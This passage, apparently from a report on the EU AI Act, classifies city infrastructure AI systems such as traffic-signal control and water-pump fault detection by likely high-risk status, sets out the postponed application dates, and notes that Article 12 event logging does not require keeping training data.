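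For city infrastructure, the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III covers safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a particular model counts as a safety component depends on its purpose, so the following classification is tentative:

| City system | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Model that controls traffic signals | High-risk if its failure would endanger road users |
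| Fault detector for a water pump | High-risk if it protects people or the water supply |
| Neighbourhood demand forecast | Probably not high-risk if the company uses it only to buy power |
| Air-quality forecast | Not in the infrastructure category |

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

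From then on, high-risk systems will also have to record events automatically under Article 12 of the Act. That article does not explicitly require them to keep every reading they train on. A node could therefore have a complete event log and still lack the training data needed to unlearn an attack.
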